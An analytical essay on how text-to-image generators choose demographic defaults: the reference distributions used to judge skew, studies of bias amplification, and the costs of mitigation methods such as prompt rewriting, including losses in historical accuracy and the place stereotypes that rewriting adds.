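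Asking users questions doesn't remove defaults entirely. The language model scores how important each detail is, and Hahn and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that everyone would agree on this. If race gets a low score, the system will not ask about it. The suggested answers can also contain defaults. In one example, the suggested cuisines were American, Indian, European and Chinese, a list that treats all of Europe as having one cuisine and leaves out Africa.

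A request for a picture of a person also leaves open more details than an assistant can ask about. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses this by training assistants to ask useful questions when they can ask only a few.

A varied set is quicker, because the user can look at several pictures and pick one. It takes more computing time, and it works less well for stories, since few people want to read four to choose one. Users may also bring the old default back if they pick stereotyped pictures as readily as they did in the experiments by Gao, Xia and Zhong. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) proposes letting users control how a set varies and check the result. A designer producing hundreds of pictures may find that worthwhile, but it is a lot of work for someone who wants only one.

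With a setting, the user only has to choose once. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) found that people prefer controls in a dedicated place to interruptions mid-task. But participants in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), a study of software that recommends content, said that opening the settings takes them away from what they came to do. They favoured prompts that appear during normal use, and several suggested a simple version with advanced options behind it.

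A setting needs an initial value, which applies to everyone who never opens the setting, probably the majority of users. A system that asks users what they want also needs a default, because some users will skip the questions and automated software may have nobody to ask. Giving users more control reduces how often the default matters, but a developer still has to choose one.

### Whether any default can still be criticised

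One objection to the impossibility argument is that, if no default is neutral, calling a default biased seems to mean only that the speaker would prefer another.

The objection fails because one default can be worse than another even if neither is neutral. Some defaults are inconsistent. In Balestri's audit, OpenAI's image generator drew almost only men for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone". Few people would defend both results, whatever share of men they consider right. A developer can also fail to meet its own standard, as Google admitted it had with Gemini.

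Sorensen and colleagues offer a more general test. They call one model a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This test requires a list of objectives but no neutral point. One could use it to compare a hypothetical generator that varies only what the user left open with an uncorrected generator and with Gemini in February 2024.

| Generator | Varies people for "a person" | Accurate for "a medieval British king" | Follows "a white veterinarian" |
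|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | No | Usually | Usually |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Partly | Often not | Often not |
| Varies only open details | Yes | Usually | Usually |

The last generator is a Pareto improvement on each of the first two across these three objectives. Neither of the first two is a Pareto improvement on the other, which helps explain why people who cared about different columns argued without addressing each other's concerns.

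A critic who objects to companies setting social targets could still add "no hidden targets" to the list as a fourth objective. The last generator would then beat the uncorrected one only if its developer disclosed the rule. The generator also has to recognise historical requests as reliably as the uncorrected one does, which Gemini did not.

The test leaves many choices unsettled. In the example with two groups of users, the default fitted to the user is a Pareto improvement on the equal split, because both groups do better. It is not a Pareto improvement on the skewed default, because it satisfies 80 per cent of the larger group and the skewed default satisfies 90. Ranking those two requires combining the groups' results into a single score. The skewed default comes out ahead if every user counts equally, by 82 per cent to 80, but the fitted default comes out ahead if only the worse-off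 group's result counts, by 80 per cent to 10.

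## Biased compared with what

The word "bias" has two meanings. When a statistician calls a bathroom scale biased because it always reads two kilograms too heavy, she means only that its readings depart from a standard. Football fans who call a referee biased mean that he is unfair. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers who study image generators sometimes confuse the two. The paper reserves "bias" for a measured disparity and "fairness" for a goal about how models should represent people.

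A generator's output can be unfair without being statistically inaccurate, and vice versa. If 87 per cent of the nurses it draws are women, its output roughly matches the United States workforce, but someone may still think it unfair to keep presenting nursing as women's work. If it draws equal numbers of women and men, its output differs greatly from the workforce, but many people would call it fair.

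People who disagree about defaults often don't state the standard they are using. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) defines bias as the distance from an even split between women and men. By that definition, the generator that matches the gender ratio of the nursing workforce is heavily biased. Someone who uses the workforce as the standard would call an even split biased, even while agreeing completely about what the pictures show.

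Once someone has named a standard, calculation can show whether neutralising a default is itself a bias in the statistical sense. Whether it is a bias in the moral sense depends on which standard ought to apply, and measurement cannot settle that.

### Six reference distributions

A reference distribution is the set of shares against which someone judges an output skewed or not. There are six main candidates:

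- The training data: comparing a model's outputs with the pictures it learned from shows whether it exaggerates them, but not whether those pictures were a fair sample of anything.
- The world's population: this suits a product with users everywhere. Good figures exist for age and sex but not for race, because countries define racial groups differently and some don't record them.
- The population of the user's country: the developer has to know or guess the country, and national figures hide large local differences.
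- The workforce in a job: statistics offices publish figures for hundreds of jobs. These differ between countries, and they reflect past discrimination as well as people's preferences.
- Equal shares: every group appears equally often, whatever its size.
- A hoped-for future: someone chooses the shares they would like to see. A hospital that wants to recruit more men might ask for pictures in which a third of the nurses are men.

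In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) suggest several sources for real-world demographic figures, including American labour statistics, the United Nations, the World Bank and Eurostat. No such source exists for a hoped-for future, so people sometimes use equal shares instead. For example, Jung and colleagues say that one may want pictures of chief executives to show as many women as men.

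Equal shares depend on how someone has divided people into groups, even though they seem to need no data. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for adjusting image generators, sets a target of 20 per cent for each of five racial groups. If a developer split one of those groups in two and kept equal shares, its members would go from 20 to 33 per cent of the pictures with no change in the population. The method also sets a target of glasses on half of all faces, which is hard to defend as a matter of justice. Researchers often choose an even split because it is convenient, and Smith and colleagues criticise one group of studies for adopting it without a good reason.

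### Measuring the distance

Once someone has chosen a reference, total variation distance measures how far an output is from it. For each group, take the difference between its share of the output, p, and its share of the reference, q. Ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + ...)

The result is the smallest share of the pictures that someone would have to replace to match the reference. With two groups, it is the difference between a group's share of the output and its share of the reference.

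Women, for example, made up 87.3 per cent of registered nurses employed in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

| Women among the nurses drawn | Distance from the workforce | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 points | 45 points |
| 87% | 0 points | 37 points |
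| 70% | 17 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 37 points | 0 points |

The figure of 95 per cent is realistic. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that women made up about 96 per cent of the people shown in nursing jobs across five open image generators.

A developer who lowers the share from 95 to 87 per cent brings the output closer to both the workforce figure and equal shares, so people who favour either reference can support the change. Below 87 per cent, moving closer to equal shares means moving further from the workforce. At 50 per cent, the output is 37 points from the workforce figure, more than four times the 8-point gap before the correction. Critics who say that correcting a default adds a bias are right about this case if the workforce is the standard.

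How much the choice of reference matters depends on the job. Women are 50.5 per cent of American judges and magistrates, so comparing images with the actual workforce gives nearly the same result as comparing them with an even split. Women are only 25.9 per cent of surgeons. A generator that draws women as 10 per cent of surgeons shows too few by either reference. If it draws them as between 26 and 50 per cent, it shows too many compared with the workforce but too few compared with an even split.

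Measuring one attribute at a time can hide a skew. Suppose half the people in a set of pictures are white men and half are Black women. The set matches equal shares for gender and for race, yet it contains no white women and no Black men. If the reference gives each of the four combinations a quarter of the pictures, the distance between the set and the reference is 50 points.

Jung and colleagues' measure addresses this by reporting the worst mismatch among many combinations of attributes. It is hard to apply to many attributes because the number of combinations grows very fast. Jung and colleagues cite a case in which 27 attributes produce more than 7 billion combinations, so an auditor would need billions of pictures.

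Measuring a model's distance from a target also doesn't establish how far is too far. Smith and colleagues found that many studies name a target but set no limit beyond which a model fails. One exception allowed five points on either side of the American workforce figure, and only 8 of 43 jobs fell within that range.

Any such limit has to allow for chance. If a generator shows nurses as women 87 per cent of the time in the long run, a sample of 100 pictures will usually contain between 80 and 94 women. Smaller samples vary more. When people labelled 50 pictures from each of two models adjusted with *EquiSteer*, about 15 per cent of the faces were white, while the target was 20 per cent. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

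### Facts, statistics and neither

The right reference depends partly on the prompt. Jung and colleagues give the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup. Only men played in that tournament, so an auditor shouldn't penalise a generator for drawing only men. They apply the same reasoning to German soldiers in 1943, one of the subjects Gemini got wrong.

For prompts like these, a fact limits who can appear. When a prompt names a job, the output can usually be compared with a statistic instead, such as the share of nurses who are men or of surgeons who are women. There is no such fact or statistic for "a person", because the prompt doesn't say which population the person comes from.

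A prompt can settle one attribute of a person and leave another open. A prompt for a player at the 2022 men's World Cup settles gender, because all the players were men. Their ethnicity varied, so a developer who wanted a reference for that would need the make-up of the squads. Even when statistics exist for a prompt, the developer may have to choose which to use. The prompt "a nurse", for example, doesn't specify which country's nurses to compare the output with.

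In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a system that asks the user to choose a reference. If the user wants American figures for doctors, a language model looks up each group's share, cites its sources and gives a confidence score. It then writes versions of the prompt for the different groups, and the system uses them in proportion to those shares. Nizam and Davis want the choice of target to be visible so that others can dispute it, and they don't claim to know which target is correct.

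Looking up a statistic isn't straightforward either. In one illustration, the model's figure for the share of doctors who are White is 55.2 per cent, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 65.5 per cent for most American physicians. Part of the difference probably comes from the categories, because the bureau records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race and its White figure therefore includes many Hispanic people. Two developers trying to match the workforce could choose targets about ten points apart.

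When the language model finds no reliable statistic, the system divides the pictures equally among the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale. Nizam and Davis say this commonly happens for "a smiling person" and "someone living in poverty", though the second example is doubtful because the World Bank publishes estimates of how many people are poor in each country. They call the equal division "demographically neutral", but it is still a choice, since nobody has shown that a sixth of the world's people have each skin type. Users can replace the equal shares with their own.

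### What the references imply for "a person"

The main references for gender are nearly the same. Women are about half of the world's population, and an equal split would also make them half. They were 47 per cent of employed Americans in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. Both models in Balestri's audit are skewed relative to all three references, Google's towards women and OpenAI's towards men.

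The benchmarks for race differ widely, but none of the obvious ones is close to the 96 per cent of faces that Balestri's classifier labelled white.

- Employed Americans: 73 per cent were White in the third quarter of 2026, which is 23 points lower. The gap is probably larger in practice, because the American figure includes many Hispanic people, whom some classifiers put in a separate group.
- The world's population: more than a third of all people live in China and India. Even if everyone elsewhere were white, 96 per cent would be about 30 points too high.
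- Equal shares among five groups: each group would get 20 per cent, a difference of 76 points.
- Training data: in LAION-5B, classifiers labelled only 50 to 60 per cent of faces as White. Google and OpenAI don't publish their own training data, so theirs may differ.

A few European countries may be about 96 per cent white, but the prompts were in English and named no country. Someone who wants "a person" to match the American workforce and someone who wants equal shares should both support lowering the default from 96 to 73 per cent white. They disagree only about whether to lower it further, to 20 per cent.

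### Whether models exaggerate the workforce

Amplification means that a model's outputs are more skewed than the reference distribution. Researchers looking for it have mostly compared outputs with either the real workforce or the training data, and the results differ between the two.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten jobs and compared them with American labour statistics. To label each face by gender and race, they used CLIP to convert it into a list of numbers, then found the group whose average was closest. These averages came from photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race.

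By this method, 99 per cent of the software developers were white, compared with 56 per cent in the 2021 workforce figures. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women.

These percentages are rough. The researchers chose some of the jobs because they were known to be imbalanced, and the method allowed only three races, so a Latino face had to count as white, Black or Asian. The workforce figures used for comparison also change over time, and by 2025 the white share of American software developers had fallen to 51.9 per cent. But a gap of more than 40 points is probably too large for these problems to explain.

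Bianchi and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion drew mostly white chefs and mostly non-white cooks, which reverses the real difference rather than exaggerating it. In the United States, 71 per cent of cooks were white in 2025, compared with 59 per cent of chefs. The researchers point out that chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and argue that the model associates whiteness with prestige.

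They also tested household objects, using the world's population as the reference. They compared pictures of "a front door" with pictures of front doors in North America, Asia and Africa, and did the same for kitchens. The pictures with no region specified were closest to the North American ones in 99 per cent of cases for doors and 96 per cent for kitchens, although most of the world's doors and kitchens are elsewhere. The comparison left out Europe, however, so some of these pictures might look just as European as North American.

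### Whether models exaggerate their training data

Seshadri and colleagues compared the images Stable Diffusion generates with its training images. For each of 62 jobs, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and took 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job. They measured amplification as the generated images' distance from an even gender split minus the training images' distance. On average, the generated images were 12.6 points further from an even split than the training images.

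Most of this difference came from the wording of the captions. For engineers, women appeared in 25 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the generated ones. Many captions state the person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. Among pictures of mechanics, 68 per cent of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30 per cent of those for men. When Seshadri and colleagues looked only at training pictures whose captions said "engineer" without mentioning gender, 10 per cent showed women, the same as in the model's output.

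The model had learned what English speakers usually mean by "engineer" when no gender is given. Across all the jobs, leaving out captions that mention gender reduced the average amplification to 8.7 points. Choosing captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 6.8, and doing both reduced it to 4.4. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.7 points. That figure understates the amplification, because many of the captions specified a gender. With captions that didn't, amplification was 2.1 points.

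After the researchers matched the captions as closely as they could, two of the four prompts still produced statistically significant amplification, which remains unexplained. The researchers also left out jobs in which the skew changed direction between the training pictures and the outputs, so their average doesn't cover every kind of error.

The example of engineers shows how much the measured distance depends on the reference. All the distances below are for the same output, in which 10 per cent of engineers are women.

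| Reference | Women | Distance from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures with no gender in the caption | 10% | 0 points |
| US architecture and engineering workforce, 2025 | 19% | 9 points |
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | 15 points |
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points |

Smith and colleagues still give the fall from 25 to 10 per cent as an example of amplification, without mentioning the captions. But Seshadri and colleagues' explanation doesn't refute Bianchi and colleagues. As Seshadri's team says, comparing a model with its training data and comparing it with the real world answer different questions. A user who types "an engineer" gets a woman one time in ten whatever the cause. The explanation matters more to developers, because it suggests that rewriting captions could reduce the skew.

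### Amplification across hundreds of jobs

Girrbach and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with newer models. They wrote 3,217 prompts about jobs, activities, places and objects, none of which mentioned gender, and used five open generators to make 200 images each per prompt. A model labelled the apparent gender of the people in the images. The researchers then removed images that showed no people, both men and women, or only people whose gender was unclear, which left about 2.3 million. In a test on 229 photographs, the labelling model made one error.

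American workforce figures were available for 365 of the jobs. Men are the majority in 187 of these and women in 178. For each group, the table gives the share of jobs in which the generator made the majority larger than it really is.

| Model | Male-majority jobs amplified | Female-majority jobs amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
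| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

Both columns would be high if the models only exaggerated existing majorities, and the second would be close to zero if they only favoured men. The results suggest a mixture. Girrbach and colleagues write that the Stable Diffusion models more often reduced the skew in female-majority jobs, but by their own counts the large version amplified it slightly more often than not.

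These counts show how often amplification occurs but not how large it is. A job that goes from 60 to 61 per cent men counts the same as one that goes from 60 to 100. The comparison is also with the workforce, so it doesn't conflict with Seshadri and colleagues' finding that an older model mostly reproduced its training data.

For the other prompts, Girrbach and colleagues had no comparable statistics, so they could describe a skew but not measure whether the models amplified it. Women made up about 9 per cent of the people shown playing computer games, for example. The researchers cite work suggesting that the typical male gamer is more a stereotype than a reality. They suspect that the models amplify the skew here too, but they have no figure for who actually plays.

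### One picture and many

A single picture of one nurse isn't evidence that the generator is biased, because it can match any of these references only by accident. If it shows a woman, the output is 100 per cent women, which is 13 percentage points from the workforce share and 50 from equal shares. If it shows a man, the output is 0 per cent women, which is 87 points from the workforce share and 50 from equal shares.

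Small sets have the same problem to a lesser degree. Even if a generator shows women and men equally often, one in eight sets of four nurses will be all women or all men. Nizam and Davis avoid this by giving each group a fixed number of pictures in a set. This works when one user asks for a hundred pictures, but when a thousand users ask for one picture each, the developer can only set the probabilities.

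Balance is usually a property of many outputs taken together. The developer can see it, and so can an auditor who runs the same prompt hundreds of times. A user who gets one picture of a male nurse cannot tell whether the generator follows the workforce's gender ratio and happened to draw a man, or whether the developer set it to draw men half the time. Someone who asks for one story about a surgeon cannot tell either.

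The overall share of women also depends on what people ask for. Suppose a generator matches the real share of women in every job, and users request nine surgeons for every nurse. Women would then make up about 32 per cent of the people in these pictures. To make women half of all the workers shown, a developer would have to depart from the real share in at least one job.

Output can be balanced across all users but one-sided for each of them. A system that always depicts nurses as women for half its users and as men for the other half is balanced overall, yet no user ever sees both. This could happen if a developer tailors the default to each user. To detect it, an auditor would have to measure the variety each user sees over time as well as the overall balance.

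## How developers change a default, and what each method costs

Developers can change a default at several points between the training data and the finished text or image. Retraining a model on different data is slow and expensive. Rewriting users' prompts is quick and cheap, so OpenAI started with that method, but it has caused some of the best-documented errors.

### Changing the training data

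Developers can correct a skewed dataset by reweighting it, which makes some training examples count more than others. Suppose women are 40 per cent of the people in a collection and the developer wants the model to learn from an equal split. Giving each picture of a woman a weight of 1.25 and each picture of a man a weight of 0.83 achieves this without adding or deleting any pictures. The method works less well for rare groups. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the pictures and the target is 10 per cent, each picture has to count about ten times, so the model learns what the group looks like from very few people.

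Filtering a dataset can also create a skew. OpenAI removed explicit pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data. The company had to develop a technique to counter this.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual imagery the filters removed, so looser filters reduced the model's bias against drawing women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual images, and OpenAI relied partly on checks of prompts and finished pictures to stop them.

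Recaptioning changes the captions on training images but not the images themselves. Based on Seshadri and colleagues' figures, simply writing "engineer" in every caption could raise the share of women among Stable Diffusion's images of engineers from 10 to about 25 per cent, still half the share needed for an equal split. Removing words such as "female" from captions might also make the model worse at following requests for a female engineer. Seshadri and colleagues didn't train a model this way, so these effects are predictions.

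### Adjusting a trained model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. AlDahoul and colleagues used it to make their twelve variants of Stable Diffusion XL. A developer can also train a single model towards target demographic shares. The model generates a batch of people, a classifier labels their faces, and training adjusts the model until the shares approach the target. The result depends on the classifier's categories and mistakes. If the classifier often labels Latino faces as white, a model can meet its target for white people while generating fewer of them than the developer intended.

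Guidance changes each picture as it forms and requires no retraining. In ordinary guidance, a diffusion model favours images that fit the prompt. The developer can add a second push towards an attribute such as "woman", so that the model draws an image x with probability proportional to

p(x) × p(c|x)^w × p(a|x)^v

Fair Diffusion, a 2023 research method, used guidance to change who appears in images. To get equal numbers of women and men, the software picks one of the two at random for each picture. The first two terms of its guidance formula are the same as in ordinary guidance. In the third, p(a|x) is how well the image fits the attribute a, and v is the strength of the extra push.

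A high value of v in the formula favours the images that fit "woman" best, which may be the most conventionally feminine ones, so the developer could get the right number of women but a narrower range of them. Each extra push also needs more computation at every step.

OpenAI used a related technique in DALL·E 3 to reduce sexual content rather than to change demographics. When a classifier flagged a picture, the system generated it again while steering away from what had triggered the flag. The rate of sexual pictures fell to 0.7 per cent on prompts chosen to provoke them. Guidance can therefore work in a commercial product, though some pictures have to be generated twice.

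### Rewriting the user's prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI began correcting DALL·E 2's defaults so that its pictures would more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company applied a new technique whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". In an internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

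That twelvefold increase is hard to interpret without a starting figure, since it could mean a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent. The test also measured whether people noticed diversity, which a generator could achieve without producing images that resemble the world's population. Stanford HAI still found substantial biases in DALL·E, often less straightforward than those in Stable Diffusion.

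OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how the technique worked, but some of the images contained words that the user hadn't asked for. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, said that generated images rarely include coherent text unless it is in the prompt. One explanation is that OpenAI's system was adding words to prompts and the model sometimes drew them.

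OpenAI openly described its prompt rewriting for DALL·E 3 in October 2023. ChatGPT already expanded short requests into detailed prompts. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to specify more varied people when users didn't describe the people they wanted. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that ChatGPT output the same system prompt instructions for different accounts, which suggests they were genuine.

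OpenAI also tried adding a second model to check the prompt and rewrite it again. OpenAI scored each combination on how closely the results matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

| Second rewriting step | Score with original instructions | Score with tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

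After weighing speed, performance and user experience, OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions but without a second step. This achieved 3.2 points of a possible 16.3-point improvement, or about a fifth. A developer's published method can therefore be much weaker than the best one it has tested.

A prompt rewriter has to describe people fully because a partial description can affect the rest of the picture. OpenAI gives the example of a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt gave her no ethnicity. The word "African" didn't have this effect.

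OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt to describe everyone in it can change the prompt's meaning, introduce new biases and conflict with what the user wants. Early versions of this rewriting sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

In January 2025, Urman and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 for "a family". The revised prompt specified an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. Such a family could exist through adoption, but the rewriter seems to have varied each person separately, a method that doesn't account for the fact that relatives usually resemble each other.

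### What OpenAI has reported since DALL·E 3

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The generator doesn't use diffusion, so guidance methods designed for diffusion models can't be applied to it directly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares it with DALL-E 3 on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", with 20 pictures per prompt.

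| Pictures of one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The new generator drew a more varied mix of people overall. The share of white people fell and the share of Black people rose by most of that amount, but the share of East Asian people dropped from 7 to 2 per cent. Both generators drew almost no Southeast Asian people and no one with very dark skin.

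The gender figures are also less balanced than the overall split suggests. If every prompt produced a man 79 per cent of the time, about one in a hundred sets of 20 pictures would show only men. But 54 per cent of the prompts produced only one gender, so GPT-4o seems to have had separate, strong defaults for different kinds of people.

The two cards also seem inconsistent about DALL·E 3. OpenAI described its default as female in 2023 but measured 86 per cent men in 2025. The 2023 description came from an early trial with users, while the 2025 figure came from OpenAI's own test prompts, which included jobs. The mix of prompts, or changes OpenAI made before launch, could explain the difference.

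OpenAI also tested prompts that imply who should appear without stating it, such as "the founding fathers". The people in the images matched OpenAI's expectations 92 per cent of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97 per cent with GPT-4o. Greater variety on open prompts evidently didn't require more errors on prompts like these. The test excludes prompts in which the user states an attribute, because OpenAI wants the model to follow such requests even when the result is historically inaccurate.

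The addendum doesn't attribute the improvement to any particular method. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training over the following months. Its stated aim had also changed. In 2022, it wanted pictures to reflect the world's population. By 2023, it accepted that its choices might not match the make-up of any region. In 2025, it described an eventual goal of adapting open prompts to each user's location. Someone checking OpenAI's progress would therefore need a different reference distribution for each of these years.

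It is unclear whether the improvement lasted. Balestri's audit of GPT Image 1.5, a later OpenAI model, found very few people with dark skin in its images, but it used different prompts and a different classifier. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report tests for sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited content, but neither has a section on who appears in ordinary pictures. Google has published less detail about its methods, but Urman and colleagues confirm that its Imagen 4 generator rewrites prompts automatically.

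### The cost in historical accuracy

Errors like Gemini's made the risks of correction widely known. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, concluded that attempts to fix image generators had backfired by failing to add variety and by adding it where it didn't belong. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide the best measurement of the second problem in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*.

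The researchers built a test called DoFaiR from 756 groups of people in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers. They used a language model to generate the events and groups, and then to label which races or genders took part, based on Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the labels and judged about 93 per cent of them correct. For each group, the researchers prompted DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for a picture showing faces, then used the FairFace classifier to label the people in it.

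They then repeated the requests with one of two added instructions. One asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other told the model to assume that anyone could belong to the group, whatever their gender or race. To measure false diversity, the researchers counted the groups in each picture, subtracted the number that really took part, and divided by the number of possible groups:

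divergence = (groups shown − groups really involved) ÷ possible groups

FairFace uses seven race categories. If only white men attended a meeting and the picture shows people of four races, the divergence for race is 3 ÷ 7, or 43 per cent.

On average, the instructions increased DALL·E 3's divergence by 181.66 per cent and reduced its factual accuracy by 11.03 per cent. The first figure is an average of four relative changes, and the gender results account for most of it. Racial divergence rose from 19 per cent to between 28 and 31 per cent, or from about 1.3 extra races in a typical picture to about two. Gender divergence started lower and roughly quadrupled, from 5 to 21 per cent. One of the two DALL·E 3 gender results is identical to a Stable Diffusion result on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The other gender result is similar, so the overall finding doesn't depend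 on the suspect one.

More diversity usually meant less accuracy. Among the racial groups tested, 55 per cent of cases became more diverse, and about two thirds of those became less accurate. But some historical groups were more mixed than the uncorrected picture showed, and in those cases added diversity could make the picture more accurate.

Wan and colleagues tried three ways to repair the damage. The first had a language model reason step by step before writing the prompt. This sometimes failed even when the model correctly identified that only men took part, because it then generated a plan to include women anyway. The second had a language model recall the relevant facts and add them to the prompt. The third retrieved passages from Wikipedia, had a language model interpret them, and added the result to the prompt.

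The table shows how accurately DALL·E 3 included and left out each group, averaged over the two diversity instructions.

| Prompt | Accuracy for race | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 70.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| With facts the model recalled | 63.5% | 79.2% |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 78.4% |

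Adding facts from Wikipedia restored all the lost accuracy for gender and made the results for race more accurate than the uncorrected model's. However, the method had an advantage because the researchers had searched Wikipedia the same way to make the answer key. It would probably do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

The test also covers only historical groups, so it doesn't show whether a system that looks up facts would still vary people for an open prompt like "a doctor". A search for that prompt might return workforce statistics and lead the system to draw mostly white men again. Retrieval adds a search and another model to every request, and Stable Diffusion 2 couldn't make sensible pictures from the longer prompts. Newer systems may handle them better. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before drawing, though OpenAI hasn't published a comparable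 test of historical accuracy.

### Stereotypes that rewriting adds

A rewriter that makes the people in images more varied can also make the places less varied. Urman and colleagues tested this in a large study published in September 2026. They wrote 280 everyday prompts on 14 subjects, including housing, work, politics and policing. Each prompt had one English version that named no country and 31 versions for different combinations of language and place, such as German for Switzerland. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5.

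The researchers first measured how much naming a place changed the revised prompt. They converted each revised prompt into an embedding and calculated a markedness score:

markedness(p, m, c) = 1 − cos(e(p, m, ∅), e(p, m, c))

Here p is the original prompt, m is the system and c is the place. The term e(p, m, ∅) is the embedding of the revised prompt when the user named no place, and e(p, m, c) is the embedding when the user named c. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as their meanings diverge. A score of zero would mean that naming the place made no difference.

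The United States had the lowest average score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, which means the revised prompt for "a living room" was closest to the one for a living room in the United States. The United Kingdom was next, at 0.24 to 0.35. The highest was 0.47, for Finnish prompts about Finland in DALL·E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa also scored high.

A good system should draw different rooms in different countries, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault. Language could also explain part of the pattern, because the prompts that named no place were in English, as were those for the United States and the United Kingdom, while most of the others were translations.

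The second measurement is better evidence of a problem. For each place, the researchers found the ten added words that most distinguished it from other places, then counted how many of the 280 prompts received at least one. For the Swiss and Finnish prompts, the figure was between 77 and 96 per cent. The rewriters added "snow", "alpine" or "chalet" to nearly every prompt, whatever its subject. The researchers' flattening score averages this percentage with the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. It was highest for Swiss and Nordic places and lowest for the United States, Germany and Romania.

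The added words were often familiar stereotypes:

- Egypt got pyramids and the sphinx.
- Mexico got sombreros, cactuses and mariachi bands.
- Saudi Arabia got deserts and palms.
- A Finnish lawyer got snow-dusted buildings and a flag motif.
- An Australian opposition politician got the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

The three systems flattened mostly the same places, which a fault in one product is unlikely to explain. But two of the systems are from OpenAI and the third is from Google, so other companies' systems may behave differently.

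An image model might have drawn a koala anyway, so these results don't prove that the rewriting changes the pictures. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave two open models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, the original prompts and then GPT Image's rewritten versions, keeping all other settings the same. A third model described the pictures. The test covered English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

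| Image model | Flattening with original prompts | Flattening with revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Lightning | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Flux 2 Dev | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The revised prompts produced kangaroos and the outback for Australia, and pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. Depending on the model, 13 to 15 such words became significantly more common in the descriptions, and one or two became less common. Because the same model generated both sets of pictures, the difference must come from the rewriting.

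India was a partial exception. Both image models drew items such as bindis and dhotis even when given the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Removing the rewriting step would therefore leave some stereotypes in place.

The researchers also tested Switzerland, where they could separate the effects of translating a prompt and rewriting it. Rewriting added fondue and lederhosen, an effect additional to that of language. With five places now tested, the cause is well established for a few countries and likely for the rest. The researchers used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite the prompts, partly to save money. A larger model might stereotype places less.

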